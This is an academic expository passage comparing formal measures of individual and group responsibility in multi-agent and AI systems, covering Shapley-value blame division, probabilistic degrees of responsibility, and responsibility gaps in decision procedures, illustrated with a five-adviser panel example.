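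A strict tie-breaker also has a drawback. Suppose an adviser is almost certain that the others will argue for the action, and thinks that its own opposition would annoy the human and raise the probability of the action by 0.001. Arguing for the action now minimises the probability of harm, so the adviser has no responsibility, even though its behaviour is unchanged. Under this definition, an agent is therefore fully excused whenever it believes that somebody worse would act if it refused, however small the expected benefit of taking part.

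### A graded version and its weight

Beckers turns his condition into a degree of responsibility by adding two differences together. The comparison is with the best alternative, meaning the action that makes the outcome least likely and, if several do so equally, the one among them that is least likely to cause it. For an agent that meets his condition, the degree is

(rise in the probability of the outcome) + α × (rise in the probability of causing it),

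where the second difference counts as 0 if it is negative, and α is a weight. An agent that doesn't meet the condition gets 0.

On the majority panel with the others at 0.9, the first difference is the familiar 0.0486. Adviser 1's argument is a cause whenever it argues for the action and the human acts, which has a probability of 0.9963, and arguing against is never a cause. Its degree is therefore 0.0486 + 0.9963α. If it is certain about the others, the first difference is 0 and the second is 1, which leaves

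α.

The result is the same with five advocates, ten or a thousand. Recruiting allies beyond the number needed no longer dilutes anybody's responsibility.

Beliefs still make a difference. Beckers varies the case of the two assassins who shoot at the same moment, so that the first is known to be reliable and the second is known to almost never shoot. Suppose the first believed the second would shoot with probability 0.1, and the second believed the first would shoot with probability 0.9. By these beliefs, the first raised the probability of death by 0.9 and the second by only 0.1, so their degrees are 0.9 + α and 0.1 + α. As α grows, the gap between the degrees becomes smaller relative to their size.

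Beckers says that α expresses the relative importance of the two differences, but he doesn't suggest a value. Comparing the panel's rules gives it a clearer meaning. An adviser that is certain about the others has a degree of 1 + α under q = 5, where the harm depends on it, and α under q = 3, where it does not. So the fraction

α/(1 + α)

is how much responsibility remains when the harm would have happened anyway. If α = 1, joining in an overdetermined harm is half as bad as causing one that depended on you. If α = 1/9, it is a tenth as bad. (The degree can also exceed 1, so anyone who wants a scale from 0 to 1 has to divide by 1 + α.)

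Other measures don't determine the value of α. To match the degree of blame under certainty, the fraction would have to be 1/3 with five advocates and 1/8 with ten, which requires α = 1/2 and α = 1/7 respectively. No constant α can match both, because Beckers disagrees with Chockler and Halpern about whether extra allies should dilute responsibility.

Experiments might help. *If not me, then who?*, by Wu and Gerstenberg, studies how people's judgements of responsibility depend on how easily somebody else could have taken the person's place. This is close to what α is about, but a replaceable adviser has a substitute who is not taking part, while an adviser on the unanimous panel has four colleagues who have already argued for the same thing. Even a perfect experiment would show only how much people blame those who join in, and those judgements may be wrong.

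For designers of agents that weigh responsibility against other goals, there is at least a lower limit on α. Suppose an adviser gains g from arguing for the action and loses L multiplied by its degree of responsibility. If it is certain about the others, it will hold back only if αL is greater than g, so with α = 0 no penalty L is large enough to stop it. This is a good reason not to set α too close to zero, though it doesn't show how much responsibility such an adviser really bears.

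### Responsibility for taking a risk

Beckers's degree is 0 if the outcome doesn't happen, because the agent can't have caused it. The degree of blameworthiness uses only probabilities from before the action, so it doesn't depend on whether the outcome happens. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents can be responsible for creating a danger even if no harm follows, as when somebody drives recklessly or leaves a gun where a child can reach it.

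In one of their two examples, a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment, and a medical adviser can choose treatment A, B or C, which lower the risk to 55%, 30% and 10%. No treatment is sure to save the patient, so a definition that requires the ability to prevent the death would never hold the adviser responsible. In the other example, a self-driving car on a highway has a 0.001% risk of an accident if it keeps its speed, 0.005% if it speeds up, and zero if it pulls into a parking lot.

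Gladyshev and colleagues consider three definitions of responsibility. An agent may be responsible for exceeding a fixed risk limit that it could have stayed within, for not choosing the safest option, or for increasing the risk above its starting level. The table uses a limit of 20% for the patient and 0.001% for the car.

| Choice | Risk | Exceeded the limit? | Ignored a safer option? | Increased the risk? |
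|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 55% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treatment B | 30% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treatment C | 10% | No | No | No |
| Keep speed | 0.001% | No | Yes | No |
| Speed up | 0.005% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop | 0% | No | No | No |

Each definition gives the wrong result in some cases. If responsibility requires increasing the risk, a doctor who chooses treatment A when C is available is not responsible, though most people would want to hold him responsible. A car that had to take the safest option would stop at every parking lot. *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games* (2025), by the same four researchers, used a fixed limit, but they now point out that the law on endangerment seldom specifies one. A strict limit can also excuse everyone. If the limit for the patient were 5%, no treatment would meet it, so the adviser could choose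 A without being responsible.

Gladyshev and colleagues conclude that different applications need different definitions, and they regard the logic for expressing those definitions as their main contribution. The degree of blameworthiness can handle both examples with one formula, but it requires choosing N. Ignoring costs, the degree is 0.45 for treatment A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. For the car that keeps its speed, it is at most 0.00001, and the inconvenience of stopping reduces it further.

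All three definitions also require that the agent knew which option would lower the risk. An agent who knows that some password opens a safe, but not which one, does not meet this requirement. The doctor who never read about the side effect would therefore escape blame, unless the definitions used what he should have known instead of what he knew.

These definitions don't solve the panel's problem for individual advisers. A group is responsible only if it could have lowered the risk whatever everyone else did, and no smaller group could have. Suppose the action the five advisers recommend carries some risk of injury. Under the majority rule, any three advisers can guarantee a lower risk by arguing against the action together, but one or two can't. So every group of three is responsible and no single adviser is. On the split panel, this includes groups of one advocate and the two dissenters,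 because the definition depends on what the members could have done together, not on what each of them did.

Mu and Najib also avoid treating the others' misconduct as fixed. They subtract the lowest risk that all the agents could have achieved together from the actual risk, and call the result the attributable value. At their snowy junction, the two vehicles are certain to crash if neither brakes. If both brake, one fails to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the other with a probability of 0.6. They crash only if both fail, so the probability of a crash is 0.12. The attributable value when neither brakes is therefore 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. For the unanimous majority panel, the attributable value is 1 because the action was certain and the advisers could have ruled it out together. Yet the five degrees of blameworthiness add up to 0 when each adviser is certain about the rest.

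## Group blameworthiness and its division among members

On the unanimous majority panel, all five advisers can each have a degree of blameworthiness of 0, although together they could have stopped the action. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) address this by scoring the group and then dividing that score among its members. The group's score is based on comparing what happened with what the members could have achieved by coordinating.

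### How far a group could have lowered the probability

An individual's degree of blameworthiness compares two actions. A group's compares two epistemic states: E₁ describes the situation as it was, and E₂ describes the situation that some joint effort would have produced. The difference between them is

δ = max(0, Pr₁(outcome) − Pr₂(outcome)).

Let c(G, E) be the expected cost to a group G of bringing about the epistemic state E. It includes the effort of coordinating and the cost of whatever the members then do. The group's degree of blameworthiness relative to E₂ is

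δ × (N − max(c(G, E₂) − c(G, E₁), 0)) / N,

where N again determines how much costs matter. The group's overall degree, gb(G), is the highest value given by any E₂ that G could have brought about at a finite cost.

This approach avoids having to model the coordination. Fishermen who are about to ruin a lake could lobby for a legal limit or install sensors to monitor each catch, but a causal model of everything lobbying might cause would be too complicated. Instead, one estimates how likely the fish would have been to die out after the lobbying, and what the lobbying would have cost. It doesn't matter whether the fishermen would have wanted to lobby. Friedenberg and Halpern also require that a group be at least as blameworthy as any smaller group within it, since the larger group could leave the work to the smaller one.

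Suppose coordination on the panel is free and always works, and each adviser can change only its own argument. When all five argue for the action, any 6 − q of them could have stopped it by switching together. Groups of at least that size have blameworthiness 1 and smaller groups have 0, so the whole panel has blameworthiness 1 under every rule.

### Dividing the score

To divide the score, imagine the members joining the group one at a time. Each member gets the amount by which the group's score rises when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which they could join. This is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the benefits of cooperation. For n agents, agent j's degree of blameworthiness is

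db(j) = Σ [(|G| − 1)! (n − |G|)! / n!] × [gb(G) − gb(G without j)],

where the sum covers every group G that includes j, and |G| is the number of members in G. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the other members of G join before j and everyone else joins after.

On the unanimous majority panel, the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the third adviser joins. Each adviser is third in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so each has a degree of 1/5. The score jumps when the fifth adviser joins under q = 1 and when the first joins under q = 5, but each adviser's degree is still 1/5.

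On the split panel, any one of the three advocates could have stopped the action alone, so the group's score rises from 0 to 1 when the first advocate joins. Each advocate joins before the other two in a third of the orders and so has a degree of 1/3. The dissenters have a degree of 0 if they could not have persuaded anyone. If one dissenter could have persuaded an advocate at no cost, that dissenter also scores 1 alone, and the degree is 1/4 for that dissenter and for each advocate. If both dissenters could have done so, all five members have a degree of 1/5.

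There is a case for giving such a dissenter a share of the blame, since the court in the leather-spray case also expected managers to do more than vote the right way. But it seems wrong for the dissenter's share to equal an advocate's. The calculation depends only on what each agent could have prevented, so it treats someone who argued for the right side but failed to persuade the others like someone who argued for the wrong side.

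Friedenberg and Halpern defend their choice of the Shapley value with three axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the members' degrees add up to the score of the whole group.
- **Symmetry:** renaming the agents changes nobody's degree.
- **Strong monotonicity:** if an agent adds at least as much to every group's score in one situation as in another, its degree is at least as high in that situation.

Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three. People commonly use it to divide joint results, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses it to share credit among language-model agents.

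Efficiency has a drawback already seen in the earlier measures. With n advocates and free coordination, each advocate's degree is 1/n, so adviser 1 can still reduce its own blame by recruiting allies. A veto affects an adviser's degree only when switching has a cost. If each adviser who switches incurs a cost of 10 units and N = 100, stopping the action costs 50 units under q = 1, 30 under q = 3 and 10 under q = 5. The group's scores are then 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and each adviser's degree is 0.10, 0.14 or 0.18. Advisers with a veto are the most blameworthy because preventing the harm would have cost the least, which seems right.

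### A committee that rejects a good bill

Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate their definitions with a committee of seven, which passes a bill if at least four members vote yes. Everyone agrees that the bill ought to pass, but as long as it does, members can benefit from voting no, perhaps because their constituents dislike it. Members 1 to 5 all vote no, and the bill fails.

Member 1 believed that each of the other six had a 60% probability of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could apply social pressure at a cost of 100n, which would raise everyone's probability of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost a further 2,000. Each of the other members differs from her in one belief or cost, and each row of the table uses that member's own beliefs and costs.

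| Member | Vote | Difference from member 1 | Whole group's degree | Member's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | – | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | No | Changing her vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | No | Pressure adds 3n points instead of 5n | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | No | Pressure costs 150n instead of 100n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | No | Others would vote yes with a probability of 40% | 0.560 | 0.125 |
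| 6 | Yes | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 2 is more blameworthy than member 1 because she would have given up less by voting yes. The whole group's degree of blameworthiness stays the same, since the best plan for all seven is to apply pressure without changing her vote. In some smaller groups the best plan includes changing her vote, so she adds more to the blameworthiness of those groups.

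Member 5 is more blameworthy than member 1 because she thought her colleagues were less likely to vote yes. By her estimate, pressure from all seven would have raised the bill's chances by 0.651, compared with 0.453 by member 1's estimate. But if she had thought that hardly anybody would vote yes, she would also have thought that pressure could not save the bill, and her degree of blameworthiness would have been lower.

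Member 3 thinks pressure is less effective, which lowers the group's degree of blameworthiness, yet her own degree rises from 0.073 to 0.079. Friedenberg and Halpern explain that when the group has weaker alternatives, it can matter more that a particular member does something effective, such as changing her vote. In a reworking of the example with N = 5,000, which fits the published figures, member 1's joining one colleague already in the group raises its score from about 0.10 to 0.22, while member 3's joining raises it from about 0.06 to 0.20. The last members to join also add more under member 3's beliefs, because weaker pressure from the earlier ones has left the result more open. Member 4 also thinks the group has worse options, but her degree falls, so the direction of the change depends on the numbers.

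Member 6 voted for the bill and still has a degree of 0.022, because she could have helped to put pressure on the others. Pressure was all she could still contribute, and any colleague could contribute the same amount, so she gets exactly a seventh of the group's 0.157. The group's degree is lower than in the other rows because one certain yes made the bill less likely to fail.

### Pricing coordination and choosing beliefs

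All these figures depend on someone's estimate of how hard it would have been to coordinate. Friedenberg and Halpern say that if the fishermen had no common language or other way to communicate, each of them should have very little blameworthiness. But people can sometimes prevent a harm without communicating with each other. Each fisherman could decide alone not to overfish, and five advisers who know that an action is harmful could each argue against it without meeting. If coordination were considered impossible whenever members couldn't communicate, an operator could clear the whole majority panel of blame by keeping its members apart.

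It would be better to treat "everyone does what they already know is right" as an alternative that is always available, at no cost beyond that of the actions themselves. Communication would then matter mainly when the agents have to agree on one of several good joint plans. The formulas work with any cost function, so they allow this treatment but don't require it.

Because costs are summed across the group, the group's degree also falls as more members have to switch, even if the cost to each stays the same. Suppose that arguing against the action costs each adviser 15 units and N = 100. An adviser who could have stopped the action alone has a degree of 0.85. Under q = 1 with five advocates, all five must switch at a total cost of 75 units, so the group's degree is 0.25 and each adviser's is 0.05. With seven advocates, the total cost would be 105 units, which exceeds N, and the group's degree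 would be 0. Letting N grow with the size of the group would prevent this, but the definition includes no rule for choosing N.

It also isn't clear what a group's epistemic state would be. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either one member's beliefs or those that society thinks a reasonable agent should have. The committee example uses each member's own beliefs, which undermines efficiency. Member 1's degree is a share of 0.390 and member 5's is a share of 0.560, so the degrees in the table are not shares of a common total. Dividing a single total requires applying the same beliefs to everyone. That treats an adviser who relied on a forged safety report the same as one who knew the truth, unless the common beliefs also describe who had been deceived.

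### Blame that may not divide

Some philosophers doubt that a group's blame always belongs to its members. In *Collective Responsibility* (1968), Cooper argues that it sometimes works like the flavour of a stew, which can be delicious although none of its ingredients is. He contrasts this with a stamp collection, which is old because its stamps are. In his main example, a tennis club closes for lack of team spirit, although the members paid their subscriptions promptly and tried to be friendly, and the committee did its best. Cooper thinks one can blame the club for falling below the standard expected of clubs without blaming any member.

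Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that Cooper would reject efficiency in such cases. But he also denies that being responsible for something implies that one could have avoided it, and he thinks it unclear in what sense the club could have avoided closing. If no feasible joint effort would have saved the club, its degree of blameworthiness is 0, and efficiency correctly gives each member 0. Cooper's disagreement with them therefore starts with the club's score, before efficiency divides it among the members. Downie, in a reply also called *Collective Responsibility*, grants that some collective responsibility can't be analyzed in terms of individuals, but he denies that this kind is moral responsibility.

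The panel is more like the stamp collection. Each of the five advisers knowingly argued for a harmful action, so each did something wrong. The better objection to efficiency here is that blame, like responsibility, may have no fixed total. Friedenberg and Halpern find it more reasonable to take joint and several liability as evidence that penalties depend on other things besides blameworthiness, rather than as support for this objection. They add that blameworthiness probably matters again when the defendant who paid tries to recover some of the money from the others. Settling that dispute requires dividing the blame into shares.

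A measure without efficiency can preserve the importance of a veto. In *Quantified Group Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yazdanpanah and Dastani identify, before anyone acts, the smallest groups able to prevent an outcome. An agent's or group's degree is the largest fraction of any such group that it supplies. In their example, a congress has five Democrats, three Republicans and two Greens, a bill needs six votes, and each party votes as a block. The Democrats can defeat the bill alone, so their degree is 1. The other two parties can defeat it only together, so the Republicans get 3/5 and the Greens 2/5. On the five-adviser panel, each adviser gets 1/(6 − q), which is 1/5, 1/3 and 1 under the three rules. These values match Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility for five advocates, but here an adviser has its degree before saying anything.

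### More blame for doing better

Another problem arises when agents can respond to how the measure assigns blame. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies teams that act over many steps to maximise their reward. The total to explain is the team's inefficiency, the difference between the best expected reward it could have earned and what its actual behaviour earns. The paper calculates how much each group of agents could have gained if its members had behaved optimally while everyone else behaved as before.

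Under a proposed requirement called performance monotonicity, an agent's blame should not go up if it switches to behaviour that serves the team at least as well while the other agents' behaviour stays fixed. The Shapley value violates this requirement.

Suppose agent 1 collects data and agent 2 uses them to solve a problem. Agent 2 is sure to succeed if the data are good and sure to fail if they are faulty. It can instead use older data, which gives a 0.4 chance of success. Agent 1 has in fact collected faulty data.

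If agent 2 uses the faulty data, the team's probability of success is 0 when it could have been 1. Agent 1 alone could have raised it to 1 by collecting good data, while agent 2 alone could have raised it only to 0.4. The Shapley value therefore gives agent 1 a blame of 0.8 and agent 2 a blame of 0.2. If agent 2 uses the older data instead, the team loses only 0.6 of that probability. Neither agent could have improved this result alone, since agent 2 would not have used good data even if agent 1 had collected it, so they split the 0.6 equally. Agent 2's blame rises from 0.2 to 0.3, even though using the older data was the better choice after agent 1's mistake.

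Blaming agent 2, as the Shapley value does, would be fair if agent 2 had expected good data, because it ruled out the best result by ignoring agent 1's work. But if agent 2 knew that the data were faulty, that is a weak reason to blame it, and an agent that wanted to minimise its blame would let the team fail.

Replacing the Shapley value with another way of sharing out the whole loss won't help. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and a rule that agents who add nothing to any group get no blame. They compare several methods that give up one or more of these:

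- **Marginal contribution** blames each agent for what it could have gained by changing its behaviour alone.
- **The Banzhaf index**, which comes from the study of voting power, averages what an agent adds to every possible group of the others, giving each group equal weight instead of averaging over orders.
- **Average participation**, their own method, takes each group's possible gain, splits it equally among the members who could add something to at least one group, and averages over all groups.

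With two agents, the Banzhaf index equals the Shapley value. In the example with the faulty data, when agent 2 uses the older data, its blame falls from 0.4 to 0 under marginal contribution and from 0.3 to 0.1 under average participation.

The unanimous panel shows what each method gives up. The table lists each adviser's blame, with the total for all five in brackets. The loss to explain is always 1.

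| Method | q = 1 | q = 3 | q = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.20 (1) | 0.20 (1) | 0.20 (1) |
| Banzhaf index | 0.06 (0.31) | 0.38 (1.88) | 0.06 (0.31) |
| Marginal contribution | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (5) |
| Average participation | 0.01 (0.03) | 0.10 (0.52) | 0.20 (1) |

The Banzhaf index, which applies the everyday test of marginal contribution, assigns too much blame in total under the majority rule, where adviser 1 would tip the balance in 6 of the 16 possible groups of the others. It assigns too little under q = 1 and q = 5, where adviser 1 would tip the balance in only one group. It also gives an adviser with a veto (q = 5) no more blame than one whose four colleagues would each have been enough alone (q = 1). The total blame under average participation never exceeds the loss, but under q = 1 it leaves 97% of the loss unexplained.

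Triantafyllou and colleagues ran a similar test with four agents moving through a graph. The team earned a point at each step if at least m agents chose the lower path and lost a point otherwise, but all four always chose the upper path. With m = 1, marginal contribution assigned more blame than the team's inefficiency. With m = 2, it assigned none, while the Banzhaf index assigned too much. The total blame assigned by the Shapley value equaled the inefficiency for every m, and average participation assigned much less as m grew.

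A test of performance monotonicity used a grid with dangerous squares. One agent steered, and a second could override its moves for a penalty. The second agent planned its interventions using a model of the first, and the experimenters varied the model's accuracy. An accurate model let the second agent do as well as possible, so its blame should have been lowest then. It was lowest under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

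Investigators often have to estimate how the agents behave. When Triantafyllou and colleagues used these estimates directly in the Shapley value, agents typically received too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. They also tried a cautious version that gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, inspired by William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. No agent received too much blame under this version, but more of the loss was left unexplained as the uncertainty grew. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose. For training agents, performance monotonicity seems the riskiest property to give up, since violating it can reward an agent for making things worse.

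### Responsibility when agents take turns

The panel's advisers all argue at once, but when agents act in turn, those who act later may know more and have fewer others left to act with them. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) use extensive-form games, which represent every possible sequence of moves as a tree and record what each player knows at each point. They define three ways for a group to be responsible for an outcome. In each, the group must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would qualify.

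- **Forward responsibility:** before play begins, the group has a strategy that is sure to avoid the outcome, whatever anyone else does.
- **Strategic backward responsibility:** at some point in the actual course of play, the group could still have made sure of avoiding the outcome, given what its members knew.
- **Causal backward responsibility:** the group would have avoided the outcome by following a different strategy while everyone else kept to theirs.

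Under each definition, a group scores 1 if it contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise. Baier and colleagues then use the Shapley value to give each player a "responsibility value".

Suppose the advisers on the majority panel speak in turn and hear one another. Advisers 1 and 2 argue for the action, 3 and 4 argue against it, and 5 argues for it. Their responsibility values are:

| Type of responsibility | Advisers 1 and 2 | Advisers 3 and 4 | Adviser 5 |
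|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/5 each | 1/5 each | 1/5 |
| Strategic backward | 1/10 each | 1/10 each | 3/5 |
| Causal backward | 1/3 each | 0 | 1/3 |

Any three advisers could have ruled out the action from the start, so all have equal forward responsibility. Adviser 5 has a large strategic share because it spoke when the others were tied and could have stopped the action alone. The strategic shares of the dissenters, advisers 3 and 4, are harder to accept because both did their part. They have shares because, with either 1 or 2, they could have guaranteed a good result from the start. The last row assumes that no adviser would have reacted if another had argued differently, and it matches Friedenberg and Halpern's division.

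What the agents know can make the two backward values differ. In the firing squad with a single live bullet, only all ten marksmen together could have made sure that the prisoner survived, so each has a strategic value of 1/10. The marksman with the live bullet has a causal value of 1. These values match Chockler and Halpern's degrees of blame and responsibility, respectively.

Fixing strategies instead of actions also allows an agent's influence on others to count. In another example, four bystanders arrive one after another at a car accident with three victims, and each can help one victim. Only bystander 1 helps. If the other three would have stood by whatever the others did, each has a causal value of 1/3 for the resulting deaths. But if bystander 4 would have followed bystander 3's example, bystander 3 could have saved both remaining victims by helping one and prompting bystander 4 to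 help the other. Bystander 3's value then rises to 2/3, and bystanders 2 and 4 get 1/6 each. This result is sensible, though an investigator would need good evidence of what bystander 4 would have done.

### Shares of responsibility in probabilistic systems

Mu and Najib extend this approach to concurrent stochastic games, where agents act simultaneously, possibly over many rounds, and chance influences what happens next. A group's score is the probability of the bad outcome if its members keep their actual strategies and everyone else does whatever makes that outcome least likely.

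At their snowy junction, where neither vehicle brakes, the empty group scores 0.12, the risk that would have remained if both had braked. If only vehicle 1 keeps going, vehicle 2 brakes but fails to stop with a probability of 0.6, so vehicle 1 scores 0.6. Vehicle 2 scores 0.2 in the same way, and the two together score 1. The Shapley value averages the two possible orders:

- Vehicle 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
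- Vehicle 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to the attributable value of 0.88. Vehicle 1 has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. If both vehicles brake and crash anyway, neither bears any responsibility.

Mu and Najib's method measures how far a group's behaviour forces the outcome on everyone else, while Friedenberg and Halpern's measures how far a group could have prevented it. When coordination is free and the remaining agents would have acted as before, the two methods always give an agent the same share. This is because an agent's contribution under one method equals its contribution under the other when the agents join in reverse order, and the Shapley value averages over all orders. On the panel, Mu and Najib's method therefore also gives 1/5 to each of five advocates and 1/3 to each of three.

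It also has the same problem with performance monotonicity. In the faulty-data example, agent 2's responsibility for failure is 0.2 if it uses the data and 0.3 if it doesn't. An agent that gave enough weight to minimizing its responsibility would prefer to use data it knew to be faulty, raising the probability of failure from 0.6 to 1. Designers who want to use responsibility to discourage harm would have to check for such cases.

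Other measures for probabilistic systems build on three concepts from Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, instead of dividing a total. An agent is actively responsible if its own behaviour guaranteed an avoidable outcome, and passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome while the others acted as they did. It is contributively responsible if it belongs to a group whose behaviour guaranteed the outcome but would not have done so without that agent. With five advocates, each adviser is actively responsible under q = 1 and passively responsible under q = 5. Under the majority rule, each is only contributively responsible. Parker and colleagues introduce contributive responsibility for such overdetermined cases.

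Mu and Oren turn these yes-or-no concepts into degrees in *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) and give a shorter account in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (2026). They measure each kind of responsibility in three ways. The first is the fraction of possible histories in which the relevant condition holds. The second weights the histories by their probability. The third uses entropy, which here means how fast the number of histories that meet the condition grows as they get longer.

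The entropy measure is for tasks that go on indefinitely. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step with a probability of one half. One task requires it to succeed at every step, and another requires at least one success in every hundred steps. The second task is far easier, but the probability of never failing tends to 0 for both, so probability can't distinguish them in the long run. The entropy measure gives 0.5 for the harder task and 0.995 for the easier one.

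Mu and Oren tested the measures on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent cooperated with probability 0.75. The measures gave different results, which Mu and Oren take as a sign of the measures' importance. But the disagreement doesn't show which of them measures responsibility correctly. The degrees also aren't shares of a total, so they can't determine how two agents should split the blame for one failure. Mu and Oren leave the connection with Shapley values to future work.

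## Decision rules that leave nobody responsible, or several people at once

Someone setting up a panel may want to know in advance whether there will always be somebody to hold responsible for its decisions. The computer scientist Pavel Naumov and his co-authors study this question in several papers, using a yes-or-no notion of responsibility instead of a degree. Under their definition, called counterfactual responsibility, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it occurred and the agent had, at some point, a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. When a harmful outcome occurs, there is a responsibility gap if no individual meets this definition and diffusion of responsibility if more than one does.

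Suppose all five advisers argue for the harmful action at the same time. Under q = 5, each could have prevented it by arguing against it, so all five are responsible. Under q = 1 and q = 3, no single adviser could have prevented it, so nobody is responsible.

The everyday test gives the same results in these three cases, but counterfactual responsibility is stricter. On the split panel, any one of the three advocates would have stopped the action by switching sides, given how the others actually argued. But none of them is counterfactually responsible, because switching would not have stopped the action if the two dissenters had argued for it.

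The papers trace their definition to Harry Frankfurt, who in 1969 stated the principle of alternative possibilities: a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. But Frankfurt stated it in order to reject it, using counterexamples like the case of Jones, who could not have avoided killing Smith. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* acknowledges in a footnote that he gave such examples.

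The definition is also stricter than the principle. Every adviser on the unanimous panel could have acted differently by arguing against the action. The gap appears only because the definition requires that acting differently would have guaranteed a different outcome.

### Two factories on a river

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) adapts Halpern's example of two factories that can dump pollutant into a river. It takes 15 kilograms to kill the fish, and both factories dump everything they have.

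| Factory A's load | Factory B's load | Who is responsible for the dead fish |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | A and B |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Nobody |

In the last row, neither factory can be sure of saving the fish, because the other might dump its load. If they choose at the same time, nobody is responsible in any of the three cases where the fish die (both factories dump, or either one dumps alone).

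Suppose that B chooses after A and knows what A did. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, since by then it could have saved the fish. The gap still contains the two cases where A dumps. The result is very odd when only A dumps. A has killed the fish on its own, yet it is not responsible, because B might have dumped too.

Taking turns has a similar effect on the majority panel. Sixteen combinations of arguments lead to the harmful action. If the advisers argue at the same time, nobody is responsible in any of them. If they speak in turn and hear one another, nobody is responsible in the 10 combinations where the third argument in favour comes before adviser 5 speaks, including the unanimous one. In three others, only adviser 5 is responsible. In the last three, adviser 5 shares responsibility with adviser 4 and sometimes also with adviser 3, so taking turns closes part of the gap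 but introduces some diffusion.

The order in which agents act can also affect who is responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a salsa competition in which each team must present a woman and a man in matching colours. Ann, Bob and Charles each have a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose at the same time and nobody matches Ann, nobody is responsible for their disqualification. If Ann chooses first, both men are responsible, because either could have matched her. If she chooses last, she alone is responsible, because she could have matched one of the men, while neither of them could have guaranteed a match. But no order can remove diffusion that already exists when everyone acts at once, because each agent still has the strategy it could have used to prevent the outcome.

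### Why one agent ends up deciding

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, ask which procedures never make two agents responsible for the same outcome, good or bad. In their setting, agents act one at a time, everyone knows all the earlier moves, and chance plays no part. They call an agent a dictator at some point in the procedure if, from there, it can guarantee any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do. An elected dictatorship is a procedure in which every possible course of events passes through a point where somebody is a dictator. They prove two theorems:

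- With two agents, any procedure without diffusion has a dictator from the start.
- With any number of agents, any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship.

The proof of the general theorem reduces a procedure to the smallest one that leaves every agent's powers unchanged, for example by merging consecutive decisions by the same agent. If an agent making a final decision in this reduced procedure chooses outcome Y when another outcome was available, that agent is responsible for Y. Any other agent who could have ruled out Y earlier is also responsible. To avoid diffusion, therefore, nobody can have narrowed the options earlier, and whoever makes the final decision must have all of them available.

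For two agents, Naumov and Tao imagine a game won by whoever becomes a dictator first. In a finite two-player game with no draws and no hidden moves, one player always has a winning strategy. That player can guarantee that it becomes a dictator and then choose any outcome, so it was already a dictator at the start of the game.

With three agents, there may be nobody who has that power at the start. In one example, a colonial Assembly sends a bill either to the King, who makes the final decision, or to the Governor, who can pass it on to the King or return it to the Assembly for a final vote. Whoever makes the final decision is solely responsible for the result.

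The converses of the theorems are false, because some procedures with a dictator still diffuse responsibility. If Congress, treated as a single agent, passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure. Yet Congress is a dictator here, because it could have guaranteed either result.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove a related result about gaps that allows agents to act simultaneously. If the only outcomes are "yes" and "no" and everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. An elected dictatorship has no gaps because the dictator could always have chosen the other outcome. Conversely, if the agent at the first point where anybody can guarantee at least one outcome can guarantee "yes" but not "no", events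 can continue to "yes" without anyone ever being able to guarantee "no", which leaves nobody responsible. In a procedure without gaps, that agent must therefore be able to guarantee both outcomes.

Gaps in responsibility for harmless outcomes also count in this result, although a designer who cares only about harm can ignore them. With q = 5, somebody is responsible every time the harmful action happens, and no adviser is a dictator. The panel fails the theorem's test only because no adviser could have forced the action through, so nobody is responsible when it does not happen.

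A designer who wants exactly one adviser to be responsible for each harm has less freedom. Suppose the advisers speak in turn and adviser 1 is the only one responsible for a harm. If another adviser had a later chance to rule out the harm while it was still possible, that adviser could also end up responsible, so nobody else can have such a chance after the point where adviser 1 could have prevented the harm. Adviser 1 can therefore guarantee the harm by keeping it possible whenever it has a choice, which makes it a dictator at that point. Jiang and Naumov note that many non-trivial procedures avoid both gaps and diffusion, but in all of them, one agent has this power at some point on the way to any harm.

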